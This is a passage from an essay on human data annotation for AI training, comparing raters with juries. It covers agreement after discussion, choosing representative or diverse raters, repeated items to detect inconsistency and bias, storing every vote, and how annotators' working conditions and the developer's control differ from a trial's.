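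The 68% is uncertain because it comes from only 58 comparisons. A rough 95% interval runs from 56% to 80%, which includes the 59% measured before discussion. Agreement was higher for all seven researchers who had any strongly confident preferences after discussion, but 30 of the 58 comparisons came from one researcher, whose agreement rose only from 59% to 62%. The other six supplied two to eight each.

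Discussion raised agreement more than simply combining two people's scores did. Averaging each strongly confident researcher's original scores with their discussion partner's gave 57% agreement, compared with 68% after discussion. This suggests that people learned something from talking, though the sample was again small.

The recorded discussions help explain what the researchers could have learned. An AI model sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both found the text confusing, and in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work. A partner can often settle these by pointing to a sentence or a paper. Another 23% were about expectations, such as whether a technique would work in other settings, and 21% were about how much weight to give importance, feasibility and novelty. Talking may clarify these last two kinds of disagreement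 without resolving them.

Discussion also added 60 minutes to the 90 that the researchers spent judging each batch of 15 proposals. For most labelling tasks, a developer could save money by reserving discussion for items where raters may have missed something that a colleague could point out. Recording the researchers' confidence took much less time, but it was informative mainly after discussion.

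### Matching raters to the audience

Some courts judge similarity from the viewpoint of a work's intended audience. The evidence that the choice of raters changes the result comes from labelling and reading studies, not from that legal rule. Letting moderators choose the jury changed about one toxicity decision in seven, partly because the prediction method changed too. Expert and lay readers had opposite preferences between human and AI prose, but neither this result nor the jury result shows which labels were better.

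Coyne's distinction helps with that choice. If annotators are meant to extend the developer's judgment, it makes sense to recruit people who agree with the developer. If the question is factual, expertise matters most. If the label should reflect what the public thinks, the annotators need to represent the public, and removing those who disagree with the developer would make them less representative.

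Coyne also distinguishes representation from diversity. A representative group has about the same makeup as the population, so it may include only one or two members of a small minority. A diverse group may include more of them because they notice harms that others miss, as the reactions to the lynching reference suggest. A representative group is better for estimating how many people object, while a diverse group is better for identifying possible objections.

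Matching raters by demographic traits alone may achieve little. In PluriHarms, those traits explained very little of the variation in ratings, and people's own earlier ratings predicted their ratings much better. For some tasks, it may be more relevant to match raters by experience. Regular readers of sea fiction may represent the lighthouse story's audience better than a group with the right mix of ages and incomes.

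### Repeating and rearranging items

Ghafouri and colleagues found that some people scored identical answers very differently, which is direct evidence for including repeated items in labelling tasks. In their small supplementary survey, about 13% of annotators also gave inconsistent scores to prompts that differed only in minor wording. The online juries that decided similar cases are only a rough parallel, because their cases were not exact repeats.

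Repeats can also show whether an irrelevant feature affects the answers. In the final phase of White and Peek's project, raters saw each group of images four times with different rotations. Pictures of space have no natural "up", so rotation should not matter. On pages that included the reference image among the options, raters found it 88.4% of the time when it had the same orientation and 83.5% when it was rotated. A developer could run the same test on text by changing only the names or layout.

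Telescope raters also tended to choose images placed closer to the reference image. They shared this bias, but it had little effect on the final results because each image appeared in many random positions, so the bias acted like noise that extra ratings could reduce. Randomising the order of two chatbot answers deals with position bias in the same way. It would not help with a preference for long answers, because changing an answer's position doesn't change its length.

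### Keeping the spread of votes

A criminal jury usually has to reach a single verdict, so juries offer little evidence about the value of keeping individual votes. The best evidence comes from annotators. When Ali and colleagues trained small models to be less toxic, training on average ratings reduced toxicity more than training on majority ratings, though differences in the amount of training data may explain some of the gap.

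Coyne argues that whether the spread of raters' answers should affect training depends on what the label measures. If the question has a factual answer and raters are usually right, the majority is a reasonable estimate. If the label measures public opinion, a vote of 60 to 40 is the result, and recording only the winner discards most of it. If raters have authority to decide, a majority vote may settle the matter fairly even though many of them disagree.

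Developers have good reason to store every vote, because they can't recover individual votes from a majority label. With the votes, they can still calculate the majority, and they can also find toss-ups, change the threshold for blocking a reply, or later give more weight to the people most affected by the reply.

### Where the comparison with juries fails

Jurors hear evidence and arguments from both sides, receive legal instructions, and usually decide one case together. Annotators work much faster and mostly alone. White and Peek's 30 raters completed about 845,000 reviews in 87 days, roughly 28,000 each on average, and spent 7 to 16 seconds on a page. For *Stable diffusion models reveal a persisting human and AI gap* (2025), people recruited online scored 120 drawings on five scales, including originality, or 600 judgments each.

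Even experts may have too little time. *TASTE* gave its researchers 150 minutes for 15 proposals, or about ten minutes each, including discussion. A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum, doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. With more time, the researchers might have disagreed less, especially where someone had misread the text.

Ten seconds may be enough for a rater to record whether an insult is offensive at first sight, and a longer discussion could make the answer less like an ordinary reader's. Checking whether a story follows a novel scene by scene takes longer. A developer who wants the kind of judgment that a trial is supposed to produce would have to give raters the novel and the best arguments for and against a finding of copying, and pay them to read it all.

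Labelling also has advantages over a trial. A juror usually judges only one case, while a rater who judges hundreds of texts can learn the task and use the scale more consistently. The developer can repeat some items, compare thousands of answers, and correct for raters who always give high scores. White and Peek held orientation sessions and let raters ask questions throughout the project, so crowd work can include guidance.

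A more serious difference is who controls the process. Courts draw potential jurors from the community, both sides take part in selecting them, and a judge who is not a party to the dispute instructs the jury. A developer often recruits the raters, writes the instructions, removes people whose answers it dislikes and decides how to use the remaining answers. This control is reasonable if the raters are supposed to apply the developer's own standard, but it is hard to reconcile with a claim that they speak for the public.

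Coyne argues that annotators could have some independent authority if they were a random or representative group and the developer agreed to accept their decisions. Coyne cites the philosopher David Estlund, who argues for complying with a jury's verdict because juries tend to find the truth and because their members are chosen at random. A typical pool of crowd raters guarantees neither. Coyne warns that if a company presents the raters' labels as an independent judgment while keeping control of the process, it may appear to have passed on responsibility that it still has.

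Mistakes also have different consequences. A verdict settles one dispute, and the losing side can sometimes appeal, whereas a reward model applies what it learned from labels to many answers that no rater has seen. If raters mistake a retold plot for an original one, the model may go on rewarding similar stories, and the novelists whose plots are reused take no part in the labelling and cannot challenge it.
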